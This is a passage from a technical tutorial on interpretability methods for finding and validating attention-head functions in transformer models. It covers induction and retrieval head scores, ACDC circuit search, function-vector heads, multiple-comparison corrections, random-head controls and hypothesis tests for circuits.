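Each row of $A$ sums to 1, so the denominator is the number of tokens. This count includes tokens with no match in the template, which limits even a perfect head's score. The IOI sentence has 15 tokens, including the beginning-of-text token, and only "John" and "to" occur twice, so a perfect induction head scores 2/15.

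| Text | Previous-token, maximum | Duplicate-token, maximum | Induction, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI sentence, 15 tokens | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 50 random tokens, then the same 50 again | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, the search could find induction heads on the random text but never on the IOI sentence.

Random tokens have another advantage. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "went" because of its meaning or grammar, while in a random sequence the repetition is almost the only clue. The TransformerLens function takes text as input, and converting random tokens to text and back can change them, so a few lines of custom code are safer:

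```python
r = torch.randint(100, 20000, (1, 50))
bos = torch.tensor([[model.tokenizer.bos_token_id]])
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(torch.cat([bos, r, r], dim=1))

grid = torch.zeros(12, 12)
for layer in range(12):
    A = cache[f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_pattern"][0]  # [head, from, to]
    stripe = A.diagonal(offset=-49, dim1=1, dim2=2)    # 49 tokens back
    grid[layer] = stripe[:, -50:].mean(-1)             # second copy only
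```

This version averages over only the second copy, so a perfect head scores 1. But every target is 49 tokens back, so a head that always attends 49 tokens back would also score 1. Repeating the test with other sequence lengths distinguishes the two.

Attention to the first token also affects the scores. Many heads put most of their attention there when they are inactive. If a head puts 0.9 on the first token and 0.1 on the previous one, its previous-token score is about 0.1. With the option `exclude_bos`, which ignores attention to the first token, the score is close to 1. The first score measures how much the head attends to the previous token, and the second measures where it attends when it is active.

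The head-detection function in the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) has two pitfalls. If the user passes a list of prompts and the name of a built-in template, the function drops the user's other options, including `exclude_bos`, without a warning. With the default score, `exclude_bos` writes zeros into the cached attention patterns, which makes a user-supplied cache incorrect for later analysis.

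### What a template misses

The detector returns scores and leaves the cut-off to the user. It is also only as general as its template, which matches exact tokens.

In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic used an interactive tool to examine attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. They computed the induction score on ordinary text and found that early-layer induction heads often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching the vowel sound. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score doesn't measure this looser matching, although these heads do much the same thing as literal induction heads once they have found their target.

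*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar problem in GPT-J. Several heads with a large effect on tasks such as giving a country's capital attended like induction heads when the prompt contained worked examples, but not when it contained repeated random tokens. Random text is therefore a cleaner test of literal copying, but it misses heads that copy only when the text makes sense.

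### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy facts from a long text into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for them with a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short fact (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text and then asks about it. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if two things hold: the position it attends to most lies in the needle, and the token there is the one the model is writing. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies in this way and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, the head's score is

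$$\text{retrieval score}_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, using 3 needles, 20 text lengths and 10 positions. They classed a head as a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1.

About 3 to 6% of heads passed, and 45 to 73% scored exactly zero. The abstract gives the share that passed as less than 5%, but elsewhere the paper gives the same figure for heads scoring above 0.5, a much stricter standard.

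Unlike the induction template, this score uses the model's output, but it still measures behaviour. To test the heads' effect, Wu and colleagues masked the top 50, about 5% of the total. Every model's needle score fell below 50, while masking random heads did much less harm. Masking retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles, by 9.2% and 23.1%. The news result is more informative because the heads were selected using the same kind of task as the needle test.

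#### What later work changed

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a search requiring an exact copy can miss heads that find relevant text which the model then paraphrases or reasons about. It also cites evidence that heads found this way generalise poorly to other domains.

Averaging a head's score over a whole answer also hides changes within it. Wu and colleagues had already seen some heads copy only part of a needle, such as "eating a sandwich". *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) scores heads at each generated token. It finds that the set of active heads changes during generation, and that other heads cannot replace the ones retrieving at a given step.

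*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats the cut-off of 0.1 as a setting for the researcher to choose. Bayram's single-author preprint *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) kept 0.1 but used a score that takes less compute. The score checks only whether a head's strongest attention falls on the needle when the answer begins, not whether the head copies anything. By this measure, 4.1% of heads in LLaMA-2 7B and 8.5% in OLMo-2 7B were retrieval heads. The count for OLMo-2 ranged from 81 to 95 depending on the text lengths in the test.

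The identity of the heads varied more than their number. Bayram compared this list with one from a stricter copying score. Heads on both lists made up 47% of all heads on either list in OLMo-2 and 22% in Qwen2.5. At 22%, two lists of 59 heads share only about 21.

Passing an ablation test shows that a list contains heads the model needs, but not that it contains all of them. In OLMo-2, masking the 87 heads on the list that took less compute to produce lowered accuracy on the needle test from 100% to 0%, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5, masking 58 listed heads lowered accuracy to 58%.

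Results on Mistral 7B are a better guide to which score to trust. Bayram disabled part of the position information in half of the listed heads and, as a control, in heads supposedly uninvolved in retrieval. With the list from the score that takes less compute, recall fell by about 0.2, but the control edit cut it to 0.585, so some of the control heads must have been involved in retrieval. With the list from the copying score, recall fell to zero and the control edit had no effect. These results favour the stricter copying score, but they come from a single run.

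### Searching for the connections that matter

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, starts from the effect on the output and uses no templates. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It treats the model as a graph in which every component sends its output to later components, and removes connections from that graph one at a time:

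1. Start with the full graph and work backwards from the output.
2. Cut one connection by replacing what the sender passes to the receiver with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. If the output changes by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the connection cut. Otherwise restore it. Then move on to the next one.

ACDC usually measures the change with the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model $M$ and those of the remaining circuit $C$. It cuts the connection $e$ if

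$$\text{KL}(M \,\|\, C \setminus e) - \text{KL}(M \,\|\, C) < \tau$$

ACDC's search is greedy, which means it never reconsiders a cut. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name. Cutting the first head's connection changes nothing, so ACDC leaves it cut. The second head is now essential, so ACDC keeps its connection. The order in which ACDC visits the heads determines which one it keeps, and the final circuit doesn't show that the other could also supply the name.

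Small losses can also add up, because each test compares a circuit with the slightly smaller one, not with the full model. With $\tau = 0.01$, fifty cuts that each add 0.009 to the divergence would all pass, for a total of 0.45. ACDC users should therefore measure the finished circuit as a whole.

The choice of measure affects which heads a search keeps. Removing a negative name mover changes the model's predictions, so a search based on KL divergence may keep it, but a search that cut every connection whose removal didn't lower the logit difference would discard it.

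ACDC needs a forward pass for nearly every connection it tests. The gradient scores in the previous section approximate these tests in a few passes.

The result is a set of unlabelled connections, so the templates are still useful afterwards. Pomerants and colleagues worked in this order with protein models. Induction heads were the smallest group in those models, so searching only for induction patterns would have missed most of the heads the task depended on.

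### Heads that look right but matter little

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines induction heads by their copying behaviour on repeated sequences, then argues separately that they drive in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without further training.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested that argument in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. To find the latter, they took prompts with ten worked examples, such as countries and their capitals, and averaged each head's output over the prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, inserted the average $\bar{a}$, and measured how much the score of the right answer $y$ recovered:

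$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f$ is the model's output.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated. The typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked in about the same range for function-vector score.

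This correlation had probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on few-shot tasks (those with a few worked examples in the prompt) fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

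The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads. Their score measures an effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures only where a head attends, so function-vector heads should do better in a test of effect. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others, and the bias doesn't explain why ablating the induction heads had so little effect.

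Induction heads still matter for in-context learning as earlier work measured it, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads hurt performance on this measure more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The older and newer claims used "in-context learning" to refer to different abilities.

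Selecting a fixed share of heads, such as the top 2% by score, also always produces a list, even if the model has no heads of the type being sought. Yin and Steinhardt found very low function-vector scores in Pythia-70M and Llama 2, but this rule still classified some heads in both models as "function-vector heads".

### Grouping heads that are active together

Templates require someone to guess in advance what a head might do. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, a single-author preprint, tries to avoid this by grouping heads that focus on the same prompts. For each of 2,000 prompts, the software records the largest attention weight of every head at one position. It marks the head as $+1$ if this is above the head's own median and $-1$ otherwise. It then fits a model that predicts each head's mark $s_i$ from all the others:

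$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{other heads}) = \sigma\Big(2\sum_j J_{ij}\,s_j + 2h_i\Big)$$

A large $J_{ij}$ means that two heads are linked even after accounting for the other heads, and a clustering algorithm uses these links to group the heads. The method still relies partly on templates, because Xu used labels from attention patterns to choose the number of groups and which group to test.

Heads could be active together without affecting the output, so Xu zeroed each chosen group and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. Damage means a higher loss, lower accuracy and a lower logit for the right token (the target logit). The last three columns of the table below show how many standard deviations each group's result was from the average for the random sets.

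| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Loss | Accuracy | Target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +1.8 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +2.1 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | +36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | +2.0 | −9.9 | −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −5.6 | −0.2 | −3.0 |

Xu counts the first four as passes, the second of them weak. The evidence for some of these is thinner than the numbers suggest.

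OLMo got only 1% of the synthetic induction test right before any ablation. Its loss was 9.5, compared with 10.8 for guessing evenly among roughly 50,000 tokens. Since the model could barely do the task to begin with, doing worse after the ablation isn't good evidence that the group carries out induction.

The very large values for natural text also need careful interpretation. They depend on how much the results for the random sets vary. In OLMo these results varied very little, so the value for natural text was 20 times as large as for synthetic text, even though the loss changed less. The groups are also in the first few layers, where damage spreads furthest, while the random sets for natural text seem to come from the whole model. On synthetic text, where the random sets came from the same layers as the group, the values are only around 2. Five random sets are also few, a problem the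 next section discusses.

#### The group that failed

On natural text, the method at first found no meaningful groups in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu then sorted the prompts into four sets by which experts they activated and repeated the analysis in each set. In one set of 637 prompts, the groups agreed with the attention-pattern labels 3.05 standard deviations better than in random divisions of the prompts.

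Ablating the best group from that set improved the model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.65 on the 637 prompts and by 1.25 on the others. So the statistical signal was probably real, but the heads weren't helping the model on those prompts. The result covers one group in one model, and Xu doesn't claim that the method fails for mixture-of-experts models in general.

#### Three measures, three strengths of verdict

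On natural text, Pythia's loss barely changed, its accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, and the target logit fell by 3. Xu concludes that later layers partly made up for the missing heads and recommends the target logit as the main measure.

A fall in one logit is questionable evidence that the group matters, because subtracting 3 from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The loss, which is minus the log-probability of the right token, hardly changed on average, so the other logits must have fallen too. The drop in accuracy is better evidence.

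The same problem affects the failed group. On the 637 prompts, ablating this group lowered the target logit by 1.52. By Xu's own criterion this is damage, although the paper describes it as a change in the wrong direction. The loss improved and accuracy hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at the target logit might have passed this group.

#### Function before pattern, and pattern without function

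Xu also ran the ablation test on earlier training checkpoints, using heads selected by their labels at the end of training.

After OLMo 1B had trained on 2 billion tokens, ablating the heads that would later attend mainly to the first token lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than ablating random sets of heads did. At that point, their preference for the first token was only 0.6, compared with the 30 that Xu requires to label a head this way. Early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMoE gave similar results.

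The opposite happened with previous-token heads in Pythia 1B after 1 billion training tokens. Their preference for the previous token was already 74, but ablating them lowered the loss and left accuracy about the same.

Xu treats these results as evidence that pattern and function are separate properties. The first result has another possible explanation, though. The test shows that the model depended on those heads, but they may have been performing a different function at the time. Zeroing a head also removes any constant vector that the rest of the model relies on.

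The second result fits with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in their Pythia models. Xu's previous-token heads were at step 512. If these heads mainly supply information to induction heads, they may have been writing information that no later head could read yet.

### Whether one head should have one label

Most of these methods assign each head to a single class. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that doesn't fit in just one. Earlier work had identified it as part of the mechanism for tracking line width, because it attends from one line break to the previous one. On a wide range of text, it also joined the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and of years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three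 behaviours, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that it has three unrelated functions.

A label for a head's function can be correct but too broad. In a test that varied the year in a fixed prompt, one head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Its attention on ordinary examples had not shown this limit.

A label based on one task can also be too narrow. Another head was known for picking the right answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of the general text passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues think this is a single behaviour, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

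Attention patterns become harder to read in later layers, because a position can hold information that has little to do with its token. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written the information that the text was about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Under a template based on tokens, this attention would look like noise.

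A head's label can also go out of date during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then fell. The heads may have changed function, or they may have added a second function that spread their attention more widely. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, because heads with low induction scores still matter for few-shot tasks. Keeping all of a head's scores, along with the text used to measure each one, avoids choosing a single label.

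It is less clear how often one behaviour is spread over several heads. Several heads often do similar work, as the three name movers do, but each can be understood on its own. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are visible only in the combined attention of a few heads, but they have no confirmed example in a real language model. None of the templates above would detect such a behaviour, because they score each head separately.

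## Why a search over many heads finds false positives

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Suppose that none of them has anything to do with a task, and a researcher tests each one at the 5% level, accepting any head whose score a useless head would reach less than 5% of the time. On average,

$$1{,}024 \times 0.05 \approx 51$$

useless heads pass.

Reporting only the best head doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 1,024 useless, independent probes each classify 200 statements, half of them true. Each probe gets about 100 right, with a standard deviation of 7. A given probe has only a 0.07% chance of getting 123 or more right, but the chance that at least one of them does is

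$$1 - (1 - 0.0007)^{1{,}024} \approx 0.51$$

The best useless probe therefore typically scores 61 or 62%. With 2,000 statements it would score about 54%. The same calculation gives about 55% for the Inference-Time Intervention sweep, which had roughly 1,200 validation pairs. The sweep's best head scored 83.3%, which is too high to be explained by luck, but the order of the 48th and 49th heads could easily be due to luck.

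Real heads aren't independent, because they read the same residual stream and the sweep scores them on the same prompts. This correlation leaves the average number of false positives at 51 but makes them occur in clusters. As an extreme example, suppose the heads form 32 groups of 32 and all heads in a group always get the same result. About one sweep in five would produce no false positives, because $0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$, and the others would produce 32, 64 or more. The best useless probe would score only about 57%, since there are effectively just 32 probes. Ten high-scoring heads in neighbouring layers are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent results, because one odd sample of prompts could have raised all ten scores.

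### Correcting for the number of heads

A head's p-value is the chance that a useless head would score at least as high. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of heads $K$ and accepts a head only if

$$p \le \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

For $K = 1{,}024$ heads and $\alpha = 0.05$, the p-value threshold for each head is $\alpha/K \approx 0.000049$. The heads' false-positive probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$, so the probability of at least one false positive is at most 5%, however strongly the heads are correlated.

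This protection makes heads with a real signal easy to miss. In the example with 200 statements, a probe now needs 128 right answers, or 64%. A probe with a true accuracy of 60% would get that many only about one time in seven.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{K}$$

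and accepts the first $k$ heads. Suppose 40 heads have p-values below 0.001. The limit at rank 40 is 0.00195, so all 40 pass, although most of them might fail Bonferroni. About one useless head in 1,024 would have a p-value that low, so a list of 40 should contain about one mistake. The procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted heads, to 5%.

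*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when comparing clusters of neurons with random groups, and notes that it assumes independent tests. The procedure also remains valid under some kinds of positive correlation. For arbitrary correlation, a researcher can divide $\alpha$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$, a sum of about 7.5 for $K = 1{,}024$ heads. Findings can survive correction. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which examines models of gene activity, 63 of 95 confirmatory tests remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

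Bonferroni correction suits a claim about one particular head, and Benjamini-Hochberg is the better fit for a shortlist of heads to patch later, where a few false positives do little harm.

### Choosing heads on one split and measuring them on another

Even after a correction, the scores of the top-ranked heads are on average higher than their true accuracy. If all 1,024 probes had a true accuracy of 60%, the best would score about 71% on 200 statements. That score would be mostly due to luck on those statements, and on new ones the probe would fall back to about 60%.

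The remedy, as with the validation and test sets for probes, is to choose the head on split $A$ of the data and report its score on split $B$:

$$\hat h = \arg\max_h\, s_h^{A}, \qquad \text{reported score} = s_{\hat h}^{B}$$

The luck that raised the head's score on $A$ doesn't carry over to $B$, so its score on $B$ is unbiased if the split keeps related prompts together and the researcher uses $B$ only once. Splitting the prompts leaves fewer for each step.

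Huang split 200 word-copying prompts in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured their effects on the other. On average, ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five. The effects of all 144 heads on the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.974, so the choice would probably have been much the same on either half.

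Huang's controls reuse effects already measured for single heads, so they needed no extra forward passes, but the comparison can't detect backups or other interactions within a set of five heads.

### What each control rules out

Every control represents a null hypothesis, an explanation of the score in which the claimed finding isn't real. Rejecting one doesn't rule out the others.

| Control | Null hypothesis | What could still explain the score |
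|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations are unrelated to the labels | A feature correlated with the label |
| Untrained network | The input and architecture alone produce the score | Training added something other than the claimed function |
| Random heads | Any set of this size would do as well | The chosen heads are in more sensitive layers |
| Random heads from the same layers | Any heads in these layers would do as well | The chosen heads write larger vectors |
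| The same, with matched output size | Any heads of this depth and size would do as well | The heads matter for every task |

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are a variant of the first row in which each word keeps one random label.

Matching control heads to test heads by layer matters when the test heads cluster at one depth. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablates heads, mostly in late layers, whose attention is concentrated on a few places, and draws as many control heads from each layer as it tests there. In its largest test, with 512 heads, some layers had too few untested heads left to supply the controls. The controls there were the heads with the least concentrated attention, and in a layer where 60% of heads were being tested, a third of the controls were also test heads.

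Drawing control heads from roughly the right depth may not be enough. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) tested two kinds of control in Ultravox, an audio language model. Two random sets of heads from the same range of layers each had a larger effect than eight of the ten sets that matched the exact number of heads in each layer.

Output size can matter as much as depth. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one head of Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating controls with similar activation sizes, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with output matrices of similar size. A comparison with random heads would have made this head look far more special. Matching on size can also hide an important head, because its large output may be what makes it important.

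### How many random draws are enough

Suppose a researcher compares a score with $B$ random controls and $b$ of them do at least as well. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

The added 1 counts the real result as one of the possible draws, so the p-value can't be below $1/(B+1)$, even if the real result beats every control. With five controls, as in Xu's ablation tests, the minimum is 1/6. With twenty, it is 1/21, just under 0.05.

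With $B$ random draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. A Bonferroni-corrected 5% test over 1,024 heads therefore needs $1/(B+1) \le 0.05/1{,}024$, or about 20,500 draws. A single head can't meet this threshold with random-head controls, because there are only 1,023 other heads. If the controls must come from the same layer, there are only 31, and the p-value can't fall below 1/32. Sets of heads don't have this limit because there are so many possible sets.

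Shuffled labels offer a cheaper solution for probes. After each shuffle, the researcher refits every probe in the sweep and keeps only the best score, $M_b$. The p-value of head $h$ with score $s_h$ is then

$$p_h = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge s_h\}}{B+1}$$

This test compares each head's score with the highest score from each sweep over shuffled labels, so it needs no further correction for the number of heads. It also accounts for correlation between heads, because shuffling the labels leaves the relationships between them intact. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The ridge code from the probing section can reuse most of its work for each shuffle. Like the splits, the shuffles must take groups of related prompts into account.

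Comparing selected heads with too few random sets can make them look better or worse than they are. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about. Other researchers had steered a model's answers by forcing such heads to attend to a chosen region, and had compared the result with a single random set. Kadir and Sonntag used different versions of the attention score to select 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, and compared each with at least 20 random sets from the same layers. None of the 12 steered the answers significantly better than its controls. On a scale from −1 to 1, individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparison with only one could have made almost any selected set look good or bad.

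Das found a similar spread in audio models. Each model had to describe what one of six speakers in a recording talked about, while 100 of its heads were forced to attend to that speaker. In one model, the success rate ranged from 0.8% to 65.0% across five random sets of 100 heads. In another, it varied by only 2.5 percentage points across five sets, so researchers can't know how many draws are enough without making several.

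Kadir and Sonntag also blocked each set's attention to the image and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer. Two sets caused a larger drop than any of their 250 controls, for a p-value of 1/251. A Holm correction for 12 tests (a slightly more lenient form of Bonferroni) raises this to 0.048. They report that only these two sets survive the correction, but the other ten had just 20 controls each, so their p-values couldn't go below 1/21 and they couldn't have survived however large their effects were.

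### Six heads in a particle-physics model

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched a transformer small enough that the possible sets of heads can be counted. The model classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, by whether they came from a top quark. Its main layers have 16 heads in total. Rai and Ganguly zeroed each head in turn, chose the six with the largest effects, and then zeroed the other ten. The six-head circuit had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model.

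On its own, 0.953 sounds like strong evidence that these six heads do the work. Rai and Ganguly then tested 200 random sets of six. Their AUCs averaged 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.125, and eight sets matched or beat the circuit. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{8+1}{200+1} \approx 0.045$$

There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16. If 4% of them do as well as the circuit, about 320 sets match it, or between 140 and 620 allowing for sampling error. Someone who drew 25 random sets and kept the best would, on average, do about as well as this search did. Rai and Ganguly point out that testing all 8,008 would give an exact rank.

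A stricter control, comparing the circuit only with random sets that contain a particular first-layer head, would probably weaken the result further. That head alone reaches an AUC of about 0.868, as much as an average random set of six heads, but only 37.5% of the random sets contain it. If all eight successful sets contain it, the circuit would beat about 89% of the random sets with that head, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

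Rai and Ganguly also ranked the heads and scored the circuit on the same test set. With 16 heads and thousands of jets, this probably inflated the score very little.

They accept that the circuit isn't unique and base their argument partly on its clear structure, in which one head supplies a signal, others relay it and a last one reads it out. They assigned those roles using path patching scores, which divide each head's effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. That gap was only −0.068, on a scale where top-quark jets average about 3.7 and other jets about −2.5, so the first head's score of +4.25 corresponds to a change of about −0.29. Dividing by such a small gap makes modest effects look large, and a slightly different corruption could have reversed every sign. The signs did stay the same under a second kind of corruption, which is somewhat reassuring.

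### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis without correcting for multiple comparisons, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It compares the salmon to an untrained network with random weights.

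The paper collects published cases in which a method produced a plausible explanation of a network with random weights. Maps of the pixels behind an image classifier's decision can still look sensible after its weights are randomised. Probes read labels from random embeddings, and sparse autoencoders find seemingly meaningful features in untrained transformers. Some causal methods also fail, including searches for circuits in toy models.

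The paper also gives an example using an untrained BERT, an early language model. Across 300 film reviews, several directions in its activations correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. The paper notes that correcting for multiple comparisons would remove these findings. It then compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised copies, which is a harder test to pass.

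| What the probe predicts | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer beat guessing, but none significantly beat the untrained copies |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers beat the untrained copies |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | The last layers clearly beat copies with random layers |

For the places, the random copies kept Pythia's trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. Someone comparing the results only with guessing would have attributed to the layers geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

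Untrained networks also carry information about their inputs, which limits what a comparison with an untrained copy can show. Each token starts with its own random vector, and the residual stream carries it to later layers, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" are usually negative. A trained layer that doesn't beat its untrained copy may therefore still hold the label, and the result shows only that training didn't make the label easier to read there. The paper acknowledges this limit and focuses on the gain over the untrained copy.

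The untrained network is also a weak control for patching sweeps. An untrained GPT-2 assigns nearly equal probabilities to "Mary" and "John", so there is almost no difference for patching to change, and nearly any head in the trained model would show a larger effect. Random heads from the trained model are a much stricter control.

Testing whether a method can find real differences requires a separate positive control. For theirs, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, trained small transformers on two rules that relied on different components, confirmed this by ablation, and checked that their circuit search detected the difference.

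#### Explanations as estimates

The salmon paper's larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated target and a margin of error. A researcher specifies which questions $q$ the explanation should answer about the model, which explanations $e$ are allowed, and how to measure the error $D$ between the model's answer and the explanation's answer. The best explanation has the lowest average error:

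$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(q(\text{model}),\, e(q)\big)\big]$$

Several explanations may tie for the lowest error, and more data won't separate them. In the paper's example, two components $A$ and $B$ each copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. Keeping only $A$, only $B$, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the pair but leaves $A$ and $B$ tied.

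A different experiment separates them. If a researcher sets $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only $A$ in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both. If no such experiment is available, the paper recommends reporting all tied explanations. This would improve on ACDC, which keeps whichever of two interchangeable heads it tests last.

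Against the view that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics, which some researchers would hold, the paper argues that many of the improvements so far were themselves statistical, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity. Exploratory work is exempt from the framework because its purpose is to produce hypotheses. Under the framework, researchers can still choose questions that favour their own explanation, but they must disclose the choice.

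### Hypothesis tests for a whole circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote tests for what an ideal circuit should do and released them as `circuitry`, a package that runs on TransformerLens. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points.
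- Independence: with the circuit removed, the rest of the model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the software adds random paths to the circuit and removes a connection from each.

Shi and colleagues tried these on circuits from earlier research and on two that the makers of small transformers had built into the weights.

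| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than comparison of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are less damning than they look, because the equivalence test ignores the size of a difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 lower than the model on every prompt would fail. The passes also call for caution, because all three tests take the ideal circuit as the null hypothesis. A circuit passes unless the data prove it wrong, so using too few prompts makes passing easier. The Bonferroni correction also makes it easier for a circuit to pass as minimal, because it makes each connection harder to declare unnecessary. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence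 and independence tests miss a real flaw.

Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random circuits. The null hypothesis of the sufficiency test is that the circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time. To reject this at the 5% level with 100 random circuits, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it is far from arbitrary. But about 20% of its connections were unnecessary, as were about half of those in the greater-than circuit.

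The test's result depends on the choice of 90% as the standard. Rai and Ganguly's circuit won 192 of 200 comparisons, which gives p ≈ 0.001 against a standard of 90% but p ≈ 0.33 against 95%.

To test partial necessity, Shi and colleagues removed each circuit and compared the damage with that from removing random connections from the rest of the model. Removing any of the four published circuits did more damage. But for IOI and greater-than, replacing every activation in the model with its value on a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. Damage from removal therefore isn't a reliable measure of a circuit's quality when the replacements come from corrupted prompts.

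### Checking the results while they come in

Researchers often check a result as data come in and stop when it looks convincing, which is another kind of search. If the true effect is zero, a single test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false positive, but testing after each of ten equal batches raises that chance to about 19%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives margins of error that remain valid however often someone looks. For an average of $n$ scores between 0 and 1, a standard margin for a single look, with error probability $\delta$, is

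$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

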